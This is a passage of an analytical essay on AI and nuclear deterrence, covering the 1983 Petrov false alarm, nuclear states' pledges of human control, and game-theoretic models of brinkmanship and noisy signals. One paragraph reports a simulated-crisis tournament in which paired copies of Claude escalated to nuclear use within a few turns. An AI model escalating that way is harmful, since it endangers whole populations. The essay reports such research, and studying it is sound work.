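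The futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Enemies at war have no common exchange to impose a pause, and nobody can cancel a missile strike, so the comparison with the market understates the danger in these respects. It also overstates the danger in other ways, because the trading programs could complete a sale without anyone's approval, while publicly known military systems mostly give advice. Troops and ships also take hours or days to move, however quickly a computer plans the movement.

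Horowitz offers other reasons for doubt. Nuclear-armed states' war plans already allow for conventional defeat, so even a rapid defeat wouldn't necessarily undermine their deterrent. Faster software can also give leaders more time. If a program detects a missile launch a minute sooner, the president has an extra minute to think, unless her staff use it to act a minute earlier.

### The Petrov incident

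At the peak of its arsenal, the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads on alert (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Its ground-based radars could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an American attack. In 1983 the Soviet military added satellites called Oko to its warning system to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The satellites looked for the bright exhaust of newly launched missiles.

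Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked these warnings, had about ten minutes to decide whether they were real, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard website. He judged the alarm to be false because he expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts.

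Forden and colleagues think the cause was sunlight. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb background light. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the sensors, which registered it as missile exhaust.

The error came from a situation the designers hadn't foreseen, not from machine learning or a model that samples its answers, and a modern system can fail in the same way. The Arms Control Association gives the example of a warning program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks. The program might learn patterns that occur only in the simulations and then classify a conventional strike or a demonstration nuclear explosion as the start of an all-out attack.

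Petrov was unusually well placed to doubt the machine. According to Russia Matters, he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs. An officer using an opaque learned model might find it harder to tell when to distrust it. Running the model again might not help, since every run would start from the same misleading satellite data. The Soviets apparently responded by adding a satellite with a very different view of the missile fields, so that at least one satellite's view would always be free of reflections.

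A nuclear war might not have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, though he is often credited with preventing one and Horowitz thinks it could easily have happened. His superiors would still have had to believe his report and act on it, and Forden and colleagues say it is unclear what launch arrangements were in place. The Soviet Union had also built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so it didn't depend on launching before American missiles landed.

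The Petrov incident also does not prove that people are safer than machines. Petrov's main rule was that five missiles are too few for a real attack, and a programmer could easily have written that into the software. The rule would have failed if the Americans had opened with a small strike on the Soviet leadership. Another officer might also have passed the warning on.

False alarms weaken assurance, because Northland might retaliate even if Southland had stayed out of Midland. A state that fears a surprise attack wants to be able to launch quickly, but that makes a malfunction more dangerous. Geist and Lohn suggest that AI could ease this conflict by making early warning more reliable. Their study drew on three workshops in 2017 with experts on AI and nuclear security, who expected the riskiest period to come just after a new capability appears, before people understand its limits. Oko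 fits that pattern because it was new when it failed. By 2000 the Russians had modified it and gathered more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena, which could help them design better systems.

### The fear of losing one's weapons

A state may feel pressure to strike first even when its warning system works perfectly. Russia and China keep some of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers because they are hard to find. If AI could combine data from drones, satellites and other sensors quickly enough to track every launcher, an enemy might be able to destroy them all before their owner could fire. In a crisis, the owner might decide it had to use its missiles or lose them. The enemy could foresee this, which would give it a reason to attack even sooner.

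RAND calculations reported by Geist and Lohn show how hard such an attack would be. A launcher can keep moving while a missile is in flight, so the attacker has to destroy the whole area it could have reached. If the flight lasts ten minutes, that takes three 475-kiloton American W88 warheads per launcher. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it, and even conventional weapons might work if the flight lasted only a few minutes. Even an attacker with excellent tracking software would therefore have to station weapons close to the launchers. Their arrival would alarm the launchers' owner and could start a war that neither side intended.

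The attacker must also find every launcher. Suppose Southland has twenty, and Northland's system has a 95 percent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so Northland would probably miss at least one, which Southland could use to retaliate. If the system's estimates varied from run to run, a careful president should be even less willing to attack. Unpredictability helps deterrence here, and the danger comes from how capable the AI is, or seems to be.

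But Southland's leaders don't know Northland's figure and may assume the worst. Geist and Lohn stress that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one which nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. Zatsepina attributes to Johnson the similar view that AI's effect on escalation depends less on its technical capacity than on how others perceive its purpose. Unarmed reconnaissance drones near a missile base could cause alarm because the defender might mistake them for attack drones.

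There is some evidence that this fear affects policy. Russia once planned to abandon large silo-based missiles, but it has since invested in a new one, the Sarmat. Geist and Lohn connect the change to anxiety about American threats to Russia's mobile launchers. An enemy knows where silos are, so Russia might have to launch the missiles during an attack rather than after it. But Russian leaders were also worried about American missile defences and other ways of targeting their forces, so we can't tell from the decision how much AI contributed.

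Horowitz doubts that AI will make nuclear forces easy to destroy. The attacker would have to track launchers across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved again, while the defender was trying to hide them. Submarines would be even harder to follow, because underwater drones are small, have limited power and can't communicate easily. Some AI researchers at the RAND workshops thought a launcher's owner could fool the tracking software, which might restore the owner's confidence. Geist and Lohn also suggest verifiable agreements to keep weapons that could destroy the launchers out of range.

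These reassurances may matter least to governments that doubt their ability to retaliate. Horowitz expects such governments to take greater risks with automation, and he names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries it might tempt. A government that automated its warning or launch systems out of fear would be more exposed to false alarms. Horowitz is making a prediction, and he thinks it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

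## The case that human control keeps deterrence largely as it was

Northland's president can consult a model about the troops in the port and still decide for herself whether to go to war. If she does, Southland has to judge how much she would risk for Midland, much as it would have without the model. Many specialists in nuclear policy hold some version of this view. They expect armed forces to use AI in warning, planning and maintenance, and some think it could strengthen deterrence, provided that people still decide whether to launch. *The Unavoidable Technology: How Artificial Intelligence Can Strengthen Nuclear Stability*, by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams (2021), is an early statement of the optimistic view.

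### Why Southland would still be judging people

Lin (2025) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that in every known nuclear command arrangement, the national leadership decides whether to use the weapons and a human chain of command passes on the order. The chain is also meant to prevent unauthorised launches. Lin writes that there has been no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision. This is slightly overstated, since Lowther and McGiffin advocate an American dead hand, but their idea remains a proposal.

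Leaders have their own reasons to keep control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unlikely to give up launch decisions, and points to China's "Chairman Responsibility System", which concentrates military authority in Xi Jinping. But a ruler who fears that his officers would disobey him might instead prefer a machine, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz thought such a government's claim to have automated its weapons would be easier to believe.

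A leader who keeps the final decision may still be influenced by the model. Suppose the president would have a 30 percent chance of fighting for Midland on her own judgement, and the model recommends fighting in half its runs. If she follows the model one time in ten and her own judgement otherwise, the chance that she fights is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50%, or 32 percent. Southland's estimate of her resolve is surely too rough for a two-point difference to matter. If she follows the model half the time, the chance rises to 40 percent, and Southland would benefit from studying the model too. The case for continuity therefore depends on how much leaders defer to software, which researchers have tested in experiments.

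### What AI might improve

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argue that AI could strengthen deterrence by improving early warning and making a country's ability to retaliate harder to destroy. The United States already tries to confirm a missile attack with two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars. Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also require two independent AI systems. If each gave a false alarm in one test out of a hundred, and their errors were unrelated, both would do so in only one test out of ten thousand. Two systems trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistakes, so they specify that the two should use different data and algorithms.

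Better information could also help after a real attack had begun. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the White House, suggests that AI could help a president decide whether to retaliate at once or ride out the attack, and could track which targets other weapons had already destroyed. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, expects decision support to help a president weigh options more carefully in the few minutes available. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate, but thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

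Some of these improvements would worry an adversary. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest. The United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it, but a conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy it too, so the United States might eventually need fewer warheads. The launcher's owner would see a new way it could lose its deterrent without warning.

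Lin considers AI less risky where mistakes do little harm, where companies already do something similar, and where people have time to review the output and can check it against known facts. It also helps if everything else keeps working when the AI fails, and if someone can limit the damage. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of these criteria, but software that recommends a response to Southland does badly because nobody can check a judgement about Southland's intentions against a known answer. The safest uses of AI therefore have the least to do with Southland's doubts, which are about Northland's will to fight rather than whether its missiles work.

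People may also take time to learn how far to trust these systems. Horowitz describes a cycle in which users first overrate a new technology and miss its errors, then may underrate it after it has improved. An officer who underrates a system could dismiss a correct warning. The benefits optimists expect depend on reaching a third stage, in which users' confidence matches what the system can do.

For now, the Pentagon seems to be moving slowly with AI in the nuclear field. In 2024 Depp and Scharre warned of "creeping automation" if states reached no formal agreements. Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their argument in June 2026 in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They reported that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although projects such as cybersecurity for nuclear command systems continued. In 2024 they had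 written that China and Russia still needed convincing to accept human control. By 2026 they reported "modest progress" because China had publicly agreed to the principle, though they thought much work remained.

The review supports the view that human control keeps nuclear deterrence largely as it was. It is less reassuring about war in general, because the Pentagon is concentrating its AI work on the conventional planning and intelligence tasks that worry the pessimists.

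### What the nuclear-armed states have said

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control. The main record of these statements is the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a weapon has a human "in the loop" if a person must select and authorise each target. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon but doesn't have to approve what it does.

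| State | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022; report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI |
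| France | Joint paper with the United States and United Kingdom, mid-2022; recalled in its 2026 treaty report | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; human control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
| Russia | Comment to the UN, December 2024; report to the 2026 treaty conference | Weapons that use AI; a "decisive role" for human judgement in the nuclear field |
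| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Endorsement of a summit document on military AI, 2024; comment to the UN | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use |
| Israel | None listed | – |
| North Korea | None listed | – |

The joint American, British and French paper is dated 29 July 2022, and the three governments submitted it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that August. They repeated its main wording in the 2024 summit document, which Pakistan also endorsed.

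The American promise to keep a human involved in nuclear decisions began as a minor addition. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue at the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk that he suggested it in mid-2021 and that Pentagon officials found it odd, asking why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. The 2022 version required a human for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Trump administration's version of May 2026 keeps "informing and executing" but omits "all actions critical to", so a single person at one stage of the process might be enough to satisfy it.

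Congress has written a narrower principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The clause covers how those decisions are carried out, not the information a president receives beforehand. A bill introduced in April 2023 would have gone further by denying funds to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Depp and Scharre favour legislation because a later administration couldn't reverse it alone.

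In November 2024, after about two years of American effort, Xi Jinping joined Joe Biden in affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first statement on the subject, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. Vaddi counts it as a success but says he "wouldn't call it an agreement". The statement is also narrower than the American promise because it doesn't mention the information a leader uses to decide.

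A second understanding with China may be broader. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would cover conventional operations too, but being involved in a decision is a weaker requirement than controlling it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

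Other diplomacy in late 2026 added little detail. Officials from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France discussed their nuclear policies in New York in October, but none of their governments has publicly described the outcome, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On 4 December, 75 countries that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted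 the conference.

### Whether Russia has made a pledge

The Arms Control Association counts Russia among the states that have affirmed human control. Horowitz, writing in spring 2026, gives France, China, Britain and the United States as examples of states that have said they won't integrate AI into key nuclear decisions, and he leaves Russia out.

Part of the difference comes from Russia's wording. Its comment of December 2024 called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", but this was about weapons in general. It also opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them. In its 2026 treaty report, Russia said it makes sure at all times that people's judgement and involvement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders.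 (Both quotations come from unofficial machine translations.)

The 2026 sentence is specifically about nuclear weapons, but it describes what Russia says it does now and doesn't rule anything out for the future. A "decisive role" for human judgement could also leave a large role for software, so Russia has affirmed human control without promising to keep AI out of launch decisions. Pakistan is similarly indirect. It supports a principle and urges nuclear-armed states to adopt it, but doesn't say what Pakistan itself will do. Timing may also explain some of the disagreement, since the treaty report and Horowitz's article appeared around the same time.

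Outsiders also have reason to be sceptical of Russia's statements. Depp and Scharre note that senior Russian officials called Perimeter "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that Russia had improved it.

### What the promises leave out

Lin describes a command system in which software processes satellite and radar data, classifies it as showing an attack and gives the president a confident recommendation. The president alone decides whether to launch, so a human is technically in the loop, but all her information comes from the software. She may also accept its conclusion too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

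The American, British and French promises refer to "informing" decisions, which could rule out such a system. But Depp and Scharre ask which actions count as critical, and whether it is enough for a person to carry an algorithm's recommendation to the president. Even a label can affect the decision. If software detects a missile being fuelled, it could report "fueling", which describes what the sensors found and might lead an analyst to look for more evidence, or "preparing to launch", which is already a conclusion about the enemy's plans.

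An incident in November 1979 shows why people need information from outside the automated system. Someone accidentally loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, since a realistic training tape contains the data a real attack would produce. Someone had to check information other than those data to recognise the error.

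The promises also cover little of what happens after the first order. Vaddi imagines a president approving a general option to destroy China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find their own targets. McGuire thinks that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but that "all bets are off" afterwards. Depp and Scharre raise a related problem with nuclear-armed drones that can return to base. Firing a missile is a decision to attack, but a government could send a drone on patrol before deciding whether to use its weapon, and then lose contact with the drone. They want official US policy to rule out such drones.

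Most of the statements don't cover conventional forces. Suppose Northland lets an AI attack Southland's satellites to stop them guiding conventional missiles. If the satellites also serve Southland's nuclear forces, its leaders might think Northland was preparing a nuclear strike. Lin uses a case like this to show that AI can increase nuclear danger without being part of nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that the Pentagon's plan to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems could add to such confusion, because an enemy's cyberattack on the conventional part might look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

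### What a promise of human control gives up

If Southland believes that a person will always make Northland's launch decision, it also knows that the person can back down. By promising to keep a person in control, Northland therefore gives up any credibility that automation might have added to its threat to fight for Midland. Outsiders would find that promise very hard to verify. If Southland doubts it, some of its fear that a machine might start a nuclear war remains, but it is also less reassured.

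The United States probably gave up little by promising human control. The Pentagon officials who wondered why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions had hardly been relying on the threat to do so. The promise also helps deterrence, because assurance is part of it. If Southland withdraws from the port, it has less reason to fear that a machine will misread the withdrawal and attack anyway.

A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has more to give up by keeping humans in control. Depp and Scharre reject dead hands and instead recommend building forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. This protects Northland's own territory, but it doesn't give Northland's president a new reason to risk her cities for Midland, so human control leaves deterrence with the same problem there that it had before AI.

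North Korea, by contrast, adopted a law in September 2022 that requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would carry out the strike, so an enemy planning such an attack would have to consider both possibilities.

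## When a random response deters and when it does not

Whether a machine or an officer would order North Korea's strike, its enemies would want to know how likely a strike is if they attack and how likely it is if they don't. Supporters of automation have concentrated on making a strike more likely after an attack. Pessimists worry that automation will also make a strike more likely when there has been no attack. The simple model below combines the two probabilities. Its numbers are invented, but it illustrates what kind of randomness could help Northland.

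### Punishment with and without an attack

Suppose Southland gains G if it takes the port and Northland does nothing, and loses L if Northland strikes. Let p be the chance that Northland strikes after an invasion. Let q be the chance that it strikes although Southland has stayed out, perhaps because a model mistook an exercise for an attack. On average, invading is worth (1 − p)G − pL to Southland, and staying out is worth −qL. Southland therefore has no reason to invade if

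−qL ≥ (1 − p)G − pL

Adding pL to both sides gives the condition for deterrence:

(p − q)L ≥ (1 − p)G

The left side is the extra punishment Southland can expect if it invades, and the right side is what it can expect to gain by getting away with it.

If G is 10, L is 100 and p is 0.3, invading is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100, or −23. When q is zero, staying out is worth 0, so Southland stays out even though Northland would probably let it keep the port. When q is 0.25, staying out is worth −25, and Southland does slightly better by invading.

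A machine that might start a war whatever Southland does can therefore make Southland more afraid without making it less likely to invade. Suppose Northland's president has only a 5 percent chance of retaliating against an invasion and would never strike without one. Invading is worth 4.5 to Southland, so it invades. Northland then installs an erratic system that has a 20 percent chance of starting a war whether or not Southland invades, and otherwise leaves the decision to the president. The chance of a strike after an invasion rises from 5 to 24 percent, which would be enough to deter Southland if staying out were safe, but staying out now carries a 20 percent risk of war. Invading is worth −16.4 and staying out −20, so Southland still invades.

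The strikes that the machine would start whether or not Southland attacks make both options worse without changing which is better. But in the model, Southland has no way to protect itself. If in practice an attack might disable the machine, the risk of these strikes would give Southland a new reason to attack.

Chance deters only if the risk depends on what the target does. Johnson similarly argues that Schelling's black box deters because its response is tied to the adversary's actions. But he concludes that the dangers of leaving something to chance in AI-enabled warfare rule out any likely bargaining benefit. Lonergan argues that autonomy and speed may make threats more credible but can undermine reassurance, even if the adversary is only unsure whether anyone can revoke a decision given to a machine. In the model, this raises both p and q. With these numbers, deterrence weakens if q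 rises by more than 1.1 points for each point added to p.

Assurance doesn't have to be perfect. With p at 0.3, Southland stays out as long as q is no higher than 0.23. If the punishment were ten times worse, it would tolerate a q of up to 0.293, but never one as high as p. The political scientist Reid Pauly also concludes, without using algebra, that targets accept a larger risk of undeserved harm to avoid a more severe punishment (*The Art of Coercion*, 2025).

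Meeting the condition also does not make a situation safe. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, Southland prefers to stay out, but the two countries still have a 40 percent chance of a nuclear war that nobody provoked.

The model also has only one state making threats. When both sides make threats, each may believe the other and decide to act first. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of simulated crises in which two copies of Claude, the pairing with the most credible threats on both sides, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. A pairing with low credibility on both sides reached it on the first turn. These games therefore can't show that credibility caused the escalation, but they are a reminder that believing a threat doesn't always lead to restraint.

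### How small risks build up

As with Schelling's black box, the total risk of war from a random system grows the longer a crisis lasts. If the risk is 2 percent a turn, the risk over twenty turns is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. A turn could be a day, or each time the system reviews new intelligence.

Whether this helps Northland depends on when the risk stops. If it lasts only while Southland's troops hold the port, Southland can limit it to about 10 percent by leaving after five turns, so the risk is a reason to leave. If it continues for as long as the two armies face each other, leaving the port doesn't end it.

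Deterrence often has to last for years, so errors have far more time to add up in quiet periods than during an invasion. A 0.1 percent chance of error each week becomes about a 41 percent chance of at least one error over ten years. A system that made threats slightly more believable in a two-week crisis could therefore do more damage to assurance during the peace before it than it did good in the crisis.

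These sums assume that each turn is independent of the last, which may not be true of a model that samples its answers. If a false report misleads the model, it may make the same mistake every time officers consult it, and if its input contains nothing alarming, it may never recommend a strike. Analysts therefore can't simply multiply how often a model's answer varies by the number of days.

### Brinkmanship as an auction

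Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turns Schelling's account of brinkmanship into a formal model. He defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to win. If winning is worth w, backing down costs s and disaster costs d, a state will accept a risk r as long as w(1 − r) − dr is at least −s. Its resolve is therefore

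R = (w + s) / (w + d)

For Southland, w is 10 and d is 100. If it can back down safely, s is zero and its resolve is about 9 percent, so a 30 percent chance of retaliation easily deters it. But if Northland's unreliable machine has a 25 percent chance of striking even after Southland backs down, and a strike would mean a loss of 100, s is 25. Southland's resolve then rises to about 32 percent, and a 30 percent chance of retaliation no longer deters it.

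In Powell's model, the danger grows the longer a crisis lasts, and each state decides when to quit. He compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays the second-highest bid. The states bid in risk, and both run the risk that has built up by the time one of them gives in. If both knew which was more resolute, the less resolute state would never start bidding, so crises happen only when each has some reason to think it can outlast the other. In Powell's example, a state with a resolve of 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because holding on longer improves its chance of winning without guaranteeing it.

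Powell also cites a 1986 article in which the economist Barry Nalebuff found that the total risk states run does not depend on how quickly a crisis becomes dangerous. If the danger grows faster, states quit sooner. An accident-prone machine would then shorten the crisis over Midland but leave the total risk unchanged.

That result requires both states to know how fast the danger is growing. Suppose Southland thinks the risk is 2 percent a turn, but it is really 5 percent. Southland plans to hold the port for five turns, expecting a total risk of about 10 percent, but the actual total is about 23 percent. The result also requires the danger to end when one state quits. Northland can't promise either condition for a sampled model unless it has tested the model thoroughly and can disconnect it.

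Human crises don't fully meet these requirements either. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken lasting thirteen days. On each day either government can concede, and if neither does, there is some chance of disaster. Neither knows how bad the other thinks a war would be. Governments that fear war most concede early, so the longer the crisis lasts, the more stubborn the governments still in it are.

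Dixit and colleagues set the value of winning and the cost of losing at 1 each, and let the cost of war range from 0 to 10. They put the risk of disaster at 1 percent on the first day, raised it to match Kennedy's estimate of 20 percent when the blockade began, and made disaster certain on the last day, when American invasion plans would have gone into effect. With these figures, the chance of disaster over the whole crisis was nearly 60 percent. They describe their inputs as informed guesses, so the total is only a rough indication.

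The people involved disagreed about the risk of war far more than Kennedy's estimate suggests. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior member of a working group, and his immediate superiors put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Ellsberg later decided their estimate was wrong because they hadn't known how much control the leaders were losing. Leaders in 1962 already had trouble judging this, and an unfamiliar AI system would make it harder.

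Dixit and colleagues also say that a state practising brinkmanship must be able to "go into reverse" quickly once its opponent complies. They think it unclear whether Kennedy could. After Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, the American air force chief, Curtis LeMay, still wanted to attack. If Soviet leaders had thought that Kennedy couldn't control his generals, they would have seen nothing to gain by giving in. Southland would have the same doubt about a system that kept recommending strikes based on intelligence collected before Southland withdrew its troops.

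### When risk discourages the defender

Extra danger frightens Northland too. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) examines how this affects deterrence between two nuclear-armed states in a dispute over something neither would deliberately fight a nuclear war for, as with Midland's port. The defender chooses the size of its conventional forces, the challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to fight. A conventional war may turn nuclear by accident at a rate n. Schram expects n to be higher if launch decisions are more automated.

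Two conditions must hold for deterrence to work. Northland must be willing to fight, and Southland must expect the fighting to cost more than the port is worth. Suppose that both states value the port at v, that fighting costs each of them c per unit of time, and that a nuclear war would cost each of them N. If we leave out a constant that measures how quickly conventional wars end, Northland will fight only if its chance of winning a conventional war is at least

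1 − v / (c + nN)

while Southland will stay out only if that chance is at least

v / (c + nN)

Northland therefore needs forces strong enough to meet whichever requirement is higher. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100, and automation raises n from 0.010 to 0.012. If the port is worth 1.2 to each side, the chance of winning that Northland needs falls from 60 to about 55 percent, because the added danger discourages Southland. If the port is worth only 0.8, the chance Northland needs rises from 60 to about 64 percent, because the main obstacle is Northland's own reluctance to fight, which the added danger increases.

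Schram uses the difference to help explain why the West relied on nuclear risk to defend West Germany but avoided it in Vietnam. For an ally that matters only moderately to both sides, a more accident-prone arsenal could force Northland to station more troops there, so automation may not be a cheap way to protect allies.

In the model, states also have a reason to fight harder. A longer war leaves more time for an accident, so an attacker may use overwhelming force to finish quickly. Schram thinks this may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising so decisively in 1956. Southland might likewise respond to Northland's automation by seizing the port in a day instead of advancing step by step.

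But Schram assumes that no nuclear accident can happen unless the challenger attacks and the defender fights back, which amounts to setting q at zero. His results therefore leave out the peacetime false alarms that worry pessimists. He also treats automation as one more source of accidents, without distinguishing a machine that launches missiles from one that advises a president.

### Promises a machine might break

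Formal models of assurance usually depend on a leader having reasons to keep a promise. In Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus's model, assurances help settle a crisis by leading the state making the demand to insist on a smaller share of the disputed good. Cebul and colleagues point out that this works because the model assumes leaders suffer politically at home if they break a public assurance.

Northland's president might fear blame enough not to order a strike after promising peace. But that fear can't stop a strike that results from an unlucky draw in a system she has already put in charge. It could still lead her to take precautions, such as disconnecting the system when Southland withdraws. Southland would then need to see that she had disconnected it.

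Pauly calls the wider problem the assurance dilemma: steps that make a threat more credible tend to make the promise not to punish less credible. As one remedy, he suggests that the threatening state show it controls "spoilers", who might punish the target even after a deal. The spoilers in his cases are other governments or domestic opponents, but a machine that its owner can't reliably restrain would present the same problem.

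Iraq in the 1990s shows what can happen when a target sees no difference between complying and refusing. According to Pauly, Iraqi leaders came to believe that no amount of cooperation over their weapons programmes would end economic sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In the model's terms, he thought q had risen to equal p, and he chose to defy the inspectors.

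Cebul and colleagues tested the dilemma in a survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The survey varied which of the two countries had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or had gone on to demand more. Respondents found China's threats more believable and its assurances less believable when it was stronger, while a record of restraint made its assurances more believable. The result supports the idea that greater power to punish can make a promise of restraint harder to believe, although the respondents were members of the public, not officials.

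Cebul and colleagues recall Schelling's observation that a state that deters demonstrates its restraint in advance by doing nothing. Northland could point to every quiet day as evidence that its system doesn't attack without cause. But this evidence accumulates slowly. If the daily chance of a false strike never changed, 300 quiet days would let Southland be about 95 percent confident that it was below 1 percent, and even a 1 percent daily chance is dangerously high. The record would also be weak evidence of how the system would respond to the unusual intelligence it receives in a crisis, and Northland would have to start a new record whenever it replaced the model.

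### Signals mixed with noise

Southland has to estimate p from what Northland does. Suppose Northland would move its missile launchers out of their garrison 90 percent of the time if it were determined to fight, and 20 percent of the time if it were bluffing. Southland starts by thinking that Northland is equally likely to be determined or bluffing. If it sees the launchers move, the chance that Northland is determined rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent.

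Now suppose that in 40 percent of cases the decision depends on a model whose advice is no better than a coin flip. A determined Northland moves its launchers 74 percent of the time, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.74. For a bluffing Northland the figure is 32 percent. Seeing the launchers move raises Southland's estimate only to 70 percent. Seeing them stay put is also less informative, lowering the estimate to 28 percent instead of 11.

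The effect depends on which way the model errs. If it always recommended moving the launchers in those cases, Southland's estimate after a move would rise only to 64 percent. If it always recommended leaving them, the estimate would be 82 percent, as it was without the model. Errors that suppress a signal make it rarer but no less convincing. A state that wants to keep its warnings credible should therefore worry most about software that recommends them too often.

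A weaker signal does not always make deterrence fail. If Southland believes that a determined Northland would retaliate four times in ten, and a bluffing one never, the fall from 82 to 70 percent reduces p from about 33 to 28 percent, still far more than the 9 percent needed when compliance is safe. The pessimists' argument about ambiguous movements matters most when a threat is already close to failing, or when Southland doesn't know how much noise to allow for.

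Northland faces a similar problem when it must decide whether Southland has attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that receives uncertain evidence about which of several possible attackers struck it. The paper was written with cyberattacks in mind, but Northland would face the same uncertainty about the men without uniforms at Midland's customs post. Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence. Other apparent improvements can weaken it, including detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify and demanding too much certainty before responding.

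In this model, a defender does better if it can commit to a response in advance, which favours some form of automation. But it shouldn't promise to retaliate more after every signal. Northland's engineers would therefore have to decide which evidence should lead to a firmer response. To do this, they would need to know how reliable each kind of evidence is, which is harder when an AI model's output for the same report varies between runs.

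### Models of noisy choice

In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, a concept in game theory that allows for random mistakes. Players usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one, and the more a mistake would hurt them, the less often they make it. They also know how often other players make mistakes and plan accordingly. In 1999, Curtis Signorino applied the approach to the statistical study of international conflict, so that researchers could estimate how each state's choices depended on what it expected its opponent to do.

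In the most common version, the probability of choosing an option *a* with payoff *u*ₐ is

P(a) = exp(λuₐ) / Σ_b exp(λu_b)

where the sum runs over all the options *b*. This has the same form as the formula for sampling tokens, with payoffs instead of scores and λ instead of 1/T, so a small λ makes choices noisier, as a high temperature does.

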